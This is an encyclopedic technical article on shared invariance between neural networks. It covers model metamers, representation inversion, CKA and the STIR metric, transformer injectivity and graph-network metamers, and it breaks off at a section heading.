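# Shared invariance between neural models: testing whether one model agrees with what another treats as the same input

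## What it means for two models to treat inputs as the same

Shared invariance is the degree to which changes to an input that leave one neural network's internal activity unchanged also leave another's unchanged. Researchers measure it by constructing pairs of inputs that produce nearly the same activity in one network, though they can look quite different, and running those pairs through a second network. Most of the experiments use networks that classify images, and a few use speech. The idea comes from perception science, where researchers had long used physically different lights that look identical to work out which information the eye preserves and which it discards.

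### Layers, representations and lost differences

A neural network with $L$ layers is a composition of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$, with one function per layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input, also called a vector of activations, is the input's representation at that layer. Researchers usually compare networks using representations from the penultimate layer, just before the network computes a score for each class.

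A representation is often much smaller than the input. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked with a network that takes a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. Its last few layers hold 4,096 numbers and then 1,000. Any continuous function from 155,000 freely varying numbers to 1,000 must map some different inputs to the same output. Information can also be lost within a single layer. A standard component called a rectifier outputs zero for every negative value, so it erases the difference between −1 and −5.

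A classifier has to discard some differences between inputs. It should label a photograph of a dog "dog" whatever the pose and lighting. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example for speech, where a recogniser has to return the same word whatever the speaker and intonation. The network must therefore discard these differences somewhere between the input and the label. But the usual training objective scores only the label, so it doesn't specify which other differences the network discards.

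### Sets of inputs that share a representation

Pick a network, call it $m_1$, and pick a layer. Now put two inputs in the same group whenever $m_1$ maps both to the same representation. Every input falls into exactly one group, so the representation cuts the whole space of possible inputs into sets that do not overlap, and nothing after that layer can depend on which member of a set came in. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, call the members of such a set identically represented inputs, or IRIs:

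$$\mathrm{IRI}(x; m_1) = \{x' : m_1(x') = m_1(x)\}$$

An invariance of $m_1$ is a move from $x$ to some other member of its set, that is, a change to the input that leaves the representation unchanged. Exact equality is hard to reach in practice, so Nanda and colleagues accept any $x'$ whose representation lies within a small relative distance $\delta$ of the original's:

$$\frac{\lVert m_1(x') - m_1(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert m_1(x)\rVert_2} \le \delta$$

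With exact equality, the inputs a model treats as the same form separate sets. With a tolerance $\delta$, these sets can overlap, because $x'$ can be close enough to $x$ and $x''$ close enough to $x'$ while $x''$ is too far from $x$. Whether two inputs count as "the same" then depends partly on the choice of $\delta$.

The sets of inputs that share a representation can grow from one layer to the next but never shrink. Once two inputs have the same representation, every later layer receives the same numbers for both and so returns the same output. Many modern networks have shortcut connections that carry activations around a layer. In those networks, the argument holds only from a point where the branches rejoin, which is where Feather and colleagues match activations. Two inputs that match at a late layer generally have different activations at earlier ones.

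Mahendran and Vedaldi showed how the set of images a network treats as the same grows with depth by searching for images that reproduce a given representation. From the first few layers, they recovered the original picture almost intact. From the deepest layers, a photograph of a flamingo yielded images with several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and scales, and the network's representations of all these images were nearly indistinguishable. The search included a term that favoured natural-looking pictures. When they reduced that term considerably, the representations still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. The set that contains an ordinary photograph of a flamingo evidently also contains many images that nobody would recognise as photographs.

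### Three things that are easy to confuse with invariance

A model is sensitive to a change in its input, rather than invariant to it, when the change alters the model's representation. A single network can be too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others. Adversarial examples reveal excessive sensitivity, because a perturbation too small for a person to notice flips the network's answer. The flamingo reconstructions show that a network can also be invariant to differences that ought to matter. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), an adversarial attack looks for the largest change in output from the smallest change in input, whereas a search for identically represented inputs allows a very large change in input while trying to keep the activations the same.

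Adversarial training is the standard remedy for excess sensitivity. It trains a network to give the right label to images that an attack algorithm has altered, within a fixed small distance, to raise the network's error as much as possible. Small perturbations then have less effect on the network. The training objective covers only these small changes, so it is not obvious in advance that adversarial training should have much effect on the sets described above.

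A model can be invariant without classifying correctly. A network that outputs the same vector for every input has every possible invariance, but on CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small images in ten equally frequent classes, it would be right one time in ten. Nanda and colleagues therefore split robustness into two requirements, correct outputs and outputs that do not change when the input changes in irrelevant ways. They treat invariance of the representation as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. High accuracy does not determine a network's invariances either, because a test set is a finite sample of ordinary pictures, and most of the inputs in any set that a network represents identically are images no one has photographed or labelled.

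Two networks can produce similar representations of the same photographs and still disregard different things. Assuming otherwise is the third confusion, and it matters most for comparing networks.

### Similarity on ordinary data

The usual score for that kind of similarity is linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Run the same $n$ images through both networks. Write the first network's representations as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per neuron, and the second network's as the rows of $Y$. Subtract from every column its own mean. Then

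$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot product of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. The same number also comes out of a different calculation: tabulate how similar each image is to each other image according to the first network, do the same for the second, and take the dot product of the two tables. Linear CKA is therefore high when the two networks agree about which images resemble which. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

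By design, some differences do not affect the score. It stays the same when one network's representations are rotated or reflected, which includes renumbering the neurons, or when every activation is multiplied by the same positive constant. Adding a constant vector to every representation also has no effect, because the centring step removes it; Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, include such shifts in their list of changes that do not affect CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, and they proved that an index unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations once each has at least as many independent directions as there are images.

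Two networks can score as similar even when they use different features of an image. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones and colleagues (2022) traced much of the apparent similarity between networks to features that occur together within a picture. Jones's illustration has two cat detectors, one that relies on ears and one that relies on tails. Suppose there are 100 photographs, 50 of them of cats. Ears are visible in all the cat pictures and a tail in 48 of them, and the other pictures have neither. The first network is a single neuron that outputs 1 for cat ears and 0 otherwise, and the second is a single neuron that does the same for cat tails. With one neuron per network, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two outputs, which is 0.92 here even though the networks have no feature in common.

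Comparing the final labels would not help, since these two detectors give the same answer on 98 of the 100 pictures. Klabunde and colleagues warn in their 2023 survey that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, and that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy.

A collection with many tailless Manx cats would reveal the difference between the two detectors. But someone would first have to suspect that the tail matters, and with a real network of millions of weights, nobody knows which feature to suspect. Nanda and colleagues explain this in terms of causal inference, where a claim about invariance is a claim about what happens when someone intervenes on an input. The effects of interventions generally can't be inferred from observational data alone, which is all that linear CKA uses when it is computed on a fixed set of photographs.

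### The test in two steps

Alternatively, a network can supply the interventions. One network is the reference model, $m_1$, and the other is the target model, $m_2$.

The experimenter first takes an ordinary input $x$ and constructs a matched input $x'$ that the reference model represents in nearly the same way. To do this, the experimenter starts from an unrelated image, called the seed, and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until its representation closely matches that of $x$. Suppose the reference model is the tail detector, $x$ is a photograph of a cat and the seed is a photograph of a toucan. Adding a cat's tail to the toucan makes the detector's output match its output for the cat. Adding ears would bring the output no closer, so the procedure adds only the tail.

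In the second step, the experimenter gives both $x$ and $x'$ to the target model and checks whether its two representations, $m_2(x)$ and $m_2(x')$, are alike. The ear detector outputs 1 for the cat and 0 for the toucan, so it does not share this invariance of the tail detector, and the score of 0.92 was misleading. Because the test compares two representations from the same model, it does not require matching the neurons of one network to those of the other, and the two networks can have layers of different sizes.

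Real networks show the same gap. Nanda and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. On ordinary images, linear CKA between the copies was 0.967. They then applied the same formula to the target copy's representations of original images and of their matched inputs, and got 0.605 with one copy as the reference and 0.562 with the roles swapped. So even two networks trained the same way, with very similar representations of ordinary images, differ a good deal in which differences between inputs they ignore.

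One network can share all of another's invariances without the reverse being true. Linear CKA cannot capture this asymmetry because swapping $X$ and $Y$ leaves the score unchanged. Suppose one network discards only colour, while a second discards colour and position. Any two images that the first represents identically differ only in colour, so the second represents them identically too. But the second also represents images that differ in position identically, and the first does not. A network with constant output is the extreme case. It shares every invariance of every reference model, but when it is the reference, almost no useful network shares all of its invariances. In general, $m_2$ shares all the invariances of $m_1$ when each set of inputs that $m_1$ represents identically lies wholly inside one such set for $m_2$ or, equivalently, when $m_1(x)$ determines $m_2(x)$. If this holds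 in both directions, the two networks divide the input space identically and each representation is a re-encoding of the other.

A test only samples pairs from these sets, which may be infinite. If the target model represents the two inputs in even one pair very differently, sharing is not complete. Pairs that it represents alike, however many, only make sharing more plausible.

### Where the idea came from

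In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same colour because they set off the same responses in the eye's three kinds of cone cell. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) note in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* that metamers provided some of the original evidence that human colour vision has three kinds of receptor. Vision scientists later applied the same reasoning to texture and to crowded scenes in peripheral vision.

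The technique for constructing matched inputs has a separate history. Algorithms that run a neural network backwards, from a representation to an input that would produce it, date from the 1980s; Mahendran and Vedaldi cite one from 1986. Their 2014 paper brought representation inversion to deep image classifiers to learn what information about a picture survives at each layer. They did not use it to compare networks with each other.

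Feather and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2019. Starting from noise, they generated inputs that matched the activations of image and speech networks layer by layer, and called these inputs model metamers. They mainly wanted to know whether people could still recognise the metamers, but they also gave one network's metamers to other networks and recorded whether those networks assigned the same class as the first. This was already a comparison between networks, though a coarse one, since it only checked whether their labels matched.

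Two papers in 2022 independently replaced the labels with a graded comparison of representations. Jones and colleagues were addressing the problem of co-occurring features and wanted similarity scores to reflect only what a network uses. Nanda and colleagues started from robustness. Ordinary robustness tests check whether a network stays invariant to changes a person would consider irrelevant, which makes the person an unstated reference model. They saw that any network could take the person's place. One intended use was to check whether an updated model keeps the invariances of the version it replaces.

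Researchers have not settled on a term for matched inputs in the sense above. Some papers call them inverted images, while perception researchers call them model metamers. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) note in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* that inverted images can be regarded as a type of model metamer.

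## Finding inputs that one model represents identically

The first step of the test requires an input $x'$ that the reference model $m_1$ represents the same way as the original $x$. Ordinary photographs almost never come in such pairs, so researchers have to construct them. Their algorithms make the two representations nearly equal but not strictly equal, so the matched inputs in these experiments meet only the relaxed definition, which allows a relative tolerance $\delta$.

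### How close is close enough

Nanda and colleagues require only that $\delta$ be "small enough", but what counts as small varies from layer to layer. Suppose every representation at some layer is the sum of a part shared by all images, 10 units long, and a part specific to the image, 1 unit long and pointing in its own direction. Two unrelated images then have representations about 1.4 units apart, which is 14 per cent of the length of either. With $\delta = 0.15$, nearly any two images would count as identically represented. At a layer without the shared part, two unrelated images would be about 140 per cent of a representation's length apart, and the same $\delta$ would be strict.

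Common parts of this sort arise easily. If a layer ends in a rectifier, its activations can't be negative, so the average representation can't be zero unless every neuron outputs zero on every input. A value of $\delta$ therefore means little unless we also know how far apart the representations of ordinary inputs are at the same layer.

### Representation inversion, step by step

Representation inversion turns the search into a minimisation problem. The experimenter picks an original and a layer, runs the original through the network once, and stores the layer's output vector $m_1(x)$ as the target. Nanda and colleagues drew 1,000 originals from the CIFAR-10 training images. Feather and colleagues used 400 two-second clips of speech and 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and chair.

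Next comes the seed, the first version of $x'$. The loss is the distance between its representation and the goal,

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \lVert m_1(x') - m_1(x) \rVert_2$$

and each step of gradient descent changes the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha \, \nabla_{x'} \mathcal{L}(x')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Feather and colleagues divide the loss by $\lVert m_1(x)\rVert_2$, so they minimise the same quantity that $\delta$ limits. Inversion uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights, which stay frozen.

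A network with two input pixels and one neuron illustrates this method. The neuron outputs the sum of the pixels, $a + b$. The original is $(3, 1)$, so the target output is 4. The seed is $(0, 2)$, for which the neuron outputs 2. The loss is the squared distance between the outputs, which has the same minimum as the distance itself. Its gradient is equal for the two pixels, so every step raises both by the same amount. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first step leads to $(0.4, 2.4)$ and the second to $(0.64, 2.64)$. The sequence converges on $(1, 3)$, which has the same sum as the original. But the second pixel is still 2 higher than the first, as in the seed, whereas in the original it was 2 lower.

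Something similar happens with millions of weights. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. The gradient of the squared loss is

$$2 J^{\top}\big(m_1(x') - m_1(x)\big)$$

and it has no component along any direction in which small changes to the pixels leave the activations alone. Descent does not alter the image in those directions. In a linear network $J$ is constant, so the final image takes everything the network responds to from the original and everything else from the seed. In a real network $J$ changes as the image changes, and the division is only approximate.

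The number of steps is a practical choice. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 for each matched input. They initially capped the step length at 1 and halved the cap after every 3,000 steps, so it was 1/128 for the last 3,000.

Rectifiers can also hinder the optimization, because their derivative is zero wherever their input is negative. If a neuron at the matched layer is inactive for the seed but active for the original, the loss is high, but the gradient contains nothing that would activate the neuron. Noise seeds leave many neurons inactive. Feather and colleagues therefore replaced the derivative of the rectifier at the matched layer with 1 for all inputs and left the rectifiers at earlier layers unchanged.

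### Noise seeds and seeds from another class

Because so much of the seed survives, the choice of seed largely determines how any other network represents the matched input. Nanda and colleagues set each pixel to a random whole number from 0 to 255, with all values equally likely. Feather and colleagues started from much fainter noise, centred on mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.29 for Nanda and colleagues. They wanted to sample a model's metamers as broadly as possible without favouring any class of object at the start. Since noise contains no ears, wheels or sky, any recognisable feature in the finished image came from the optimisation, and so from the reference model.

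In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) uses a photograph from a different class as the seed, such as the toucan that acquires a cat's tail. Jones has a narrower purpose than with a noise seed, which is to remove features that usually accompany the original's class but that the reference model does not use. Another photograph of a cat would be a poor seed because it would already have ears, so a target model that relied on ears would seem to agree with a reference model that relied on tails. Jones stresses that a seed from another class works only if the search is local, because many images match the cat's representation and only those close to the seed are sure to keep the rest of the toucan intact.

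The two kinds of seed produce images that differ in how closely they resemble the target model's training data. A toucan with a tail still looks more or less like a photograph, so it is close to what the target model was trained on, though the model may also respond strongly to the beak. An image that began as static is unlike anything in the training set, so an odd response from the target model could come from the static as much as from a missing cat feature. Nanda and colleagues found that scores were fairly stable across random noise seeds, but this doesn't show how the scores would change with photographs as seeds.

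Neither method samples evenly from the inputs that a model represents identically, because each finds inputs within reach of its seeds. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that this could make one model's invariances look stranger than another's if the search happened to find that model's peculiar ones more often. They know of no reason to expect this but see no obvious way to rule it out.

### Choosing the layer

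If two inputs have the same representation at one layer of a feedforward network, they also have the same representation at every later layer, but not necessarily at earlier ones. For example, the inputs $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ give the same value at the neuron that sums the two pixels, even though they differ at both pixels.

Shortcut connections complicate the forward half. A residual block, the standard unit of networks such as ResNet18, has one branch that transforms the incoming activations $z$ into $F(z)$ and a shortcut that passes $z$ on unchanged. The block outputs their sum, $z + F(z)$. If an experimenter matches only the output of the transforming branch, so that $F(z') = F(z)$, the block's output still differs by $z' - z$ because the shortcut passes that difference on. Matching the sum removes the difference, so Feather and colleagues match only where the branches have rejoined.

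An approximate match can also get worse in later layers, which may amplify a small remaining difference into a large one. Adversarial attacks rely on the same effect when they use an imperceptible change in pixels to change the label a network assigns. A good match at a middle layer makes a good match at the output likely, but an experimenter still has to check the output.

The invariances a search finds also depend on the layer where it measures distance between images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free algorithm that holds one unit's response steady while pushing the image as far as possible from the original, as measured at a chosen earlier stage of the network. When distance was measured in pixels, the resulting images differed from the original mostly in brightness and contrast, whereas at a middle or late layer they differed mainly in texture and pose.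 An experimenter who had tried only one stage would have missed some of the changes that leave the unit's response nearly the same.

### Checking that the search worked

Gradient descent can stall, and a low loss is weak evidence that it didn't. Two random photographs would have a relative distance of 0.14 because of the large common part described above. Small errors can also matter a great deal. If the matched layer holds two class scores, 10.0 for cat and 9.9 for dog, an error of less than 1 per cent of the vector's length can reverse their order.

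Feather and colleagues therefore accepted a matched input only if it met two conditions. For the first, they drew 1,000,000 random pairs of natural images or sounds from the training data and measured how similar the activations within each pair were. These values form a null distribution, that is, the range of similarity to expect by chance. The matched pair had to fall outside it on three separate measures: Pearson's correlation (squared), Spearman's rank correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The last of these restates the relative distance, since

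$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert m_1(x)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert m_1(x) - m_1(x')\rVert_2^2} = -20 \log_{10} \delta$$

when $\delta$ is the distance actually achieved. A relative distance of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels, and 0.01 to 40.

The three measures detect different failures. If the matched input produced every activation at half its proper strength, both correlations would be perfect, but the signal-to-noise ratio would be only 6 decibels. A few very active neurons can dominate Pearson's correlation and hide a mismatch among the rest. Spearman's correlation gives those neurons no extra weight because it uses only the order of the activations.

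The second condition required the reference model to assign the matched input to the same class as the original, out of 16 classes for images or 794 for speech. For networks trained without labels, Feather and colleagues added a simple classifier on top to apply the same rule. Very few inputs met the first condition but failed the second.

Beating a million random pairs is easier than it sounds, because most random pairs show unrelated things. Two photographs of the same dog might also beat them. The correlations Feather and colleagues typically achieved were close to 1, which is stronger evidence. The first condition does exclude failures. When Feather and colleagues added a strong penalty for images that were not smooth, only 2 of 400 matched inputs for the first rectified layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, met it.

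### Models that never merge two inputs

Some models may have no strict invariances because they are injective, meaning they map different inputs to different outputs. If the reference model is injective, the only input it represents exactly like $x$ is $x$ itself. Every target model then trivially shares all of its invariances, so the strict version of the test always gives a perfect result. But an injective model can still be almost unaffected by part of its input. For example, a model that multiplied a pixel by a billionth before using it would still represent each value of that pixel differently, even though the differences would be negligible in practice.

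Language models appear to be of this type. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) is about transformers, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector at each position. In the usual design, each vector depends only on the tokens up to that position, and the model predicts the next token from the last vector. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts up to a fixed maximum length have different last vectors.

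Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the squared distance between two prompts' last vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the network's components are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point, then so is this function. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights have no chance of hitting. To rule out the first case, the researchers construct weights for each pair of prompts that make the distance non-zero. If the prompts differ in the last token, these weights pass that token through. Otherwise, the weights make the last position attend to the first token that differs. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the exceptional weights for all pairs together still have measure zero. The researchers also show that a gradient descent step cannot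 concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a set of measure zero, so training preserves the result.

The argument assumes smooth components, exact real numbers, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution. It fails if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, the vector that stands for a token at the model's input. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer and notes that it describes an idealisation, because computers store weights on a finite grid and training often involves clipping and low-precision arithmetic.

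Counting shows how much the idealisation matters. The last vector in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length passes about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts much longer ones. So on real hardware, some pairs of long prompts must have identical last vectors, although this argument doesn't provide a way to find them.

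Searches have not found any two prompts that a model represents identically. Nikolaou and colleagues compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. No two vectors were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, the threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last layer.

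Those distances are absolute, but the relaxed definition depends on relative ones. Von Strauss found that the vectors get longer with depth, which accounts for much of the apparent growth in separation. Divided by the average vector length, the distance between the closest prompts stays roughly constant across layers. He also rounded the activations of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. No prompts collided at 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding is guaranteed to keep all prompts distinct only if the rounding step is smaller than the minimum distance between them divided by the square root of the vector's dimension, and the 4-bit step exceeds that limit in the deeper layers.

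### What injectivity leaves open

The theorem shows that, at least in the idealised setting, a transformer of this kind has no strict invariances between prompts. It does not establish whether the transformer has relaxed invariances, because the proof shows only that each distance is greater than zero, not how large it is.

Other results show that the distance can be tiny. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. They proved that the vectors at the last token of each sequence become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. This is compatible with injectivity because the distance can tend to zero without reaching it, as $1/n$ does. Consistent with this, when they asked Gemini 1.5,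 a Google model, for the last digit of a long run of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, object that standard models do not meet the assumption about fading positions. Their theorem needs only a weaker assumption, that the numbers encoding position stay within fixed bounds. For any tolerance on the change in a model's predicted probabilities, there is a fixed fraction of tokens that one can change in a prompt of any length without exceeding it, as long as the last token stays the same. They tested this on a prompt of 190 zeros by making 100 versions, each with one randomly chosen digit changed. The next token stayed the same for every version in all the models they tried. Changes near the end of a prompt had the most effect and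 early ones almost none. This is indirect evidence about representations, because the theorem concerns predictions and different vectors can yield similar predictions.

More direct evidence comes from *TIDE* (2026), which proposes a change to the transformer architecture. It compares how a standard Llama-style model with a billion weights represents sentences that differ in a single token. Across 150 template sentences, the average distance between the two representations stayed small through most of the network and widened only in the last few layers. When the differing tokens were numbers, the distance was still small at the end of the network. An experimenter could therefore find approximately matched prompts in such a model, perhaps starting with sentences that differ only in a number, though whether a given pair qualifies still depends on $\delta$.

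### Why gradient descent struggles with text

Gradient descent is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts. It can use the derivative with respect to a token's embedding, but after one step the altered vector generally corresponds to no token. Replacing it with the nearest real token means a jump far larger than the small step for which the gradient is reliable, so the match may get worse.

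One option is to leave the vectors as they are and give up on readable text. The injectivity theorem then doesn't apply, because it covers only the finite set of real prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues note that individual transformer components, treated as functions of continuous vectors, do map different inputs to the same output. Pairs found this way may be true invariances of the network, but a second model with a different vocabulary could not take them as input.

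The alternative is to search among real tokens. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of length 20. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid searching them all by assuming access to the vector at every position of a layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so they try candidates until one reproduces it, fix that token and move on to the second. This takes at most 640,000 trials. They use gradients only to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in the small version of GPT-2, the method recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. An existing method that uses gradients to optimise a whole prompt took even longer and recovered nothing.

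The failed method may still have found prompts useful for a cross-model test, which needs different prompts with nearly identical representations. Such prompts would have scored zero because the score counted only correct tokens. The successful method can't supply them because it returns the original prompt. To allow for a different prompt, an experimenter would have to match only the last vector or accept looser matches at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

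### Matched inputs for graph networks

The same problem is milder for graph neural networks, and researchers have built matched inputs for them. The input to such a network is a set of nodes, a list of features for each node, and the links between nodes. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations and the features are ones and zeros. At each layer, the network updates a node's vector by combining it with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors.

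Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, first kept the links fixed and searched for new features. They started from random values with the same mean and spread as the originals and minimised the squared relative distance between activations. For binary features, they gave each feature a continuous score, set the features with the highest scores to 1 and the others to 0, and passed only the binary version to the network. This rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so they computed the gradient as though the rounding had not happened and applied it to the scores. This method, called the straight-through estimator, produces valid inputs, but its gradient is inexact.

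The search succeeded across six types of network and five datasets. On Cora, a graph convolutional network, one of the simplest types, still gave 96 per cent of the nodes the same label when the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction). On PubMed, another citation dataset, every network gave at least 99.8 per cent of the nodes the same label, with feature similarities between 0.19 and 0.43. Label agreement is the weaker part of Feather and colleagues' check, although Xu and colleagues also report an activation similarity of 98.7 per cent in one example on PubMed. In networks with four layers, the new features differed more from the originals when the search matched a deeper layer.

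Xu and colleagues explain the result by counting directions. If a node has $d$ input features and the Jacobian has rank $r$, the activations respond to small input changes in $r$ independent directions and not in the remaining $d - r$. The two-pixel network above has $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so small changes in one direction have no effect. On this account, wider hidden layers should reduce invariance because they allow a higher rank. Widening them from 16 to 64 neurons did reduce it, as did adversarial training, shortcut connections and a smoother substitute for the rectifier. Xu and colleagues also cite PubMed, which has the fewest features, because most of the networks were less invariant on it. This is weaker evidence, since PubMed is also the only one of the five datasets with continuous features, which are easier to optimise.

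Next they fixed the features and searched for new links, in two types of network. The resulting graphs were almost 100 per cent similar to the originals by a standard measure of structure, yet only about 80 per cent of labels agreed. They take this to suggest that structural metamers do not exist for these networks, but some certainly do, and a search with inexact gradients may have missed them. For example, six nodes with identical features can be linked as two separate triangles or as one ring of six. In both graphs every node has the same features and two neighbours, so either type of network computes the same vectors for both. The measure of structural similarity cannot distinguish these graphs either, so it would have scored such a metamer as a copy of the original. Real nodes rarely have identical features, which may be why structural metamers are hard to find.

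Xu and colleagues also passed matched inputs from one network to another, but they retrained each network on features generated from every other network, then tested it on the original PubMed data. The largest drop in accuracy they report is from 75.8 to 71.1 per cent, though they describe some of the drops as dramatic. Good accuracy after retraining means that the matched features still contain enough information to learn the task. It does not show whether the second network, without retraining, would have represented the original and matched graphs alike.

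## Measuring whether a second model agrees

Once the matched inputs exist, the experimenter runs them through the target model $m_2$. Let $X$ be a batch of $n$ originals and $X'$ the batch of their matched inputs, in the same order, so that $m_1(X') \approx m_1(X)$. The target model turns the two batches into two tables of activations, $m_2(X)$ and $m_2(X')$. If it shares the reference model's invariances, these tables should be alike, so Nanda and colleagues define the degree of sharing as

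$$S_i(m_2 \mid m_1, X, X', S_r) = S_r\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

$S_r$ can be any score of similarity between two sets of representations. The target model comes before the bar and the reference model after it.

### STIR

Similarity Through Inverted Representations, or STIR, is this measure with linear CKA as $S_r$, averaged over $k$ repetitions:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

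Each repetition uses a new batch of originals and new matched inputs. Averaging reduces the influence of any one draw of images or seeds.

STIR uses linear CKA to compare two similarity tables from the target model, one for the original inputs and one for the matched inputs. The score is high when the two tables have the same pattern. For example, if the target represents two cat photographs alike and a lorry differently, it should also represent the cats' two matched inputs alike and the lorry's differently. STIR therefore gives one score for a whole batch. It doesn't identify which matched inputs the target represents like their originals, and it never directly uses the distance between $m_2(x)$ and $m_2(x')$.

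The two models can be compared at any layers. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) writes STIR with a layer index on each model and also applies it to two layers of a single network. Inputs that match exactly at one layer of a feedforward network also match at every later layer, so the STIR of a later layer relative to an earlier one should be 1. A lower score would show how much imperfect matching had reduced it.

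### A worked example with three coordinates

Suppose every input consists of three independent numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Model $m_1$ outputs $(x_1, x_2)$ and model $m_2$ outputs only $x_1$. Any change to the input that leaves $m_1$'s output the same also leaves $m_2$'s output the same, but changing $x_2$ alone changes only $m_1$'s output. A measure of shared invariance should therefore give a perfect score when $m_1$ is the reference and a lower score when $m_2$ is.

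Ordinary linear CKA can't do this because it is symmetric. In a large sample, the dot product of a column of activations with itself is about $n$, and the dot product of two independent columns is negligible by comparison. The only column of $m_2$ matches the first column of $m_1$ and is unrelated to the second, so the numerator is $n^2$. The denominator is $\sqrt{n^2 + n^2}$ for $m_1$ times $n$ for $m_2$:

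$$\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_1(X), m_2(X)\big) \approx \frac{n^2}{\sqrt{2}\,n \cdot n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Now take $m_1$ as the reference and start from a random seed $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$, whose coordinates also have unit variance. Gradient descent moves the first two coordinates to $x_1$ and $x_2$ but leaves the third unchanged, because $m_1$ does not depend on it. The matched input is $(x_1, x_2, s_3)$. $m_2$ outputs $x_1$ for both this input and the original, so $\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = 1$.

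With the roles swapped, descent changes only the first coordinate, and the matched input is $(x_1, s_2, s_3)$. Model $m_1$ outputs $(x_1, x_2)$ for the original and $(x_1, s_2)$ for the matched input. The first columns are identical and the second columns are unrelated, which gives

$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_1 \mid m_2) \approx \frac{n^2}{\sqrt{2}\,n \cdot \sqrt{2}\,n} = 0.5$$

The score of 0.5 depends on the seeds, so it can't be read as the share of $m_1$'s coordinates that agree. If the seeds' standard deviation is $\sigma$ instead of 1, the score becomes $1/\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^4)}$. That is 0.71 when all the seeds are identical ($\sigma = 0$) and 0.17 when $\sigma = 2$, although neither model has changed. The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If $m_1$ output $x_2/2$ instead of $x_2$, $\mathrm{STIR}(m_1 \mid m_2)$ would be 0.94, even though $m_1$ would still respond to every change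 in $x_2$. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so the score can be high despite disagreement in the others.

### A near relative of STIR

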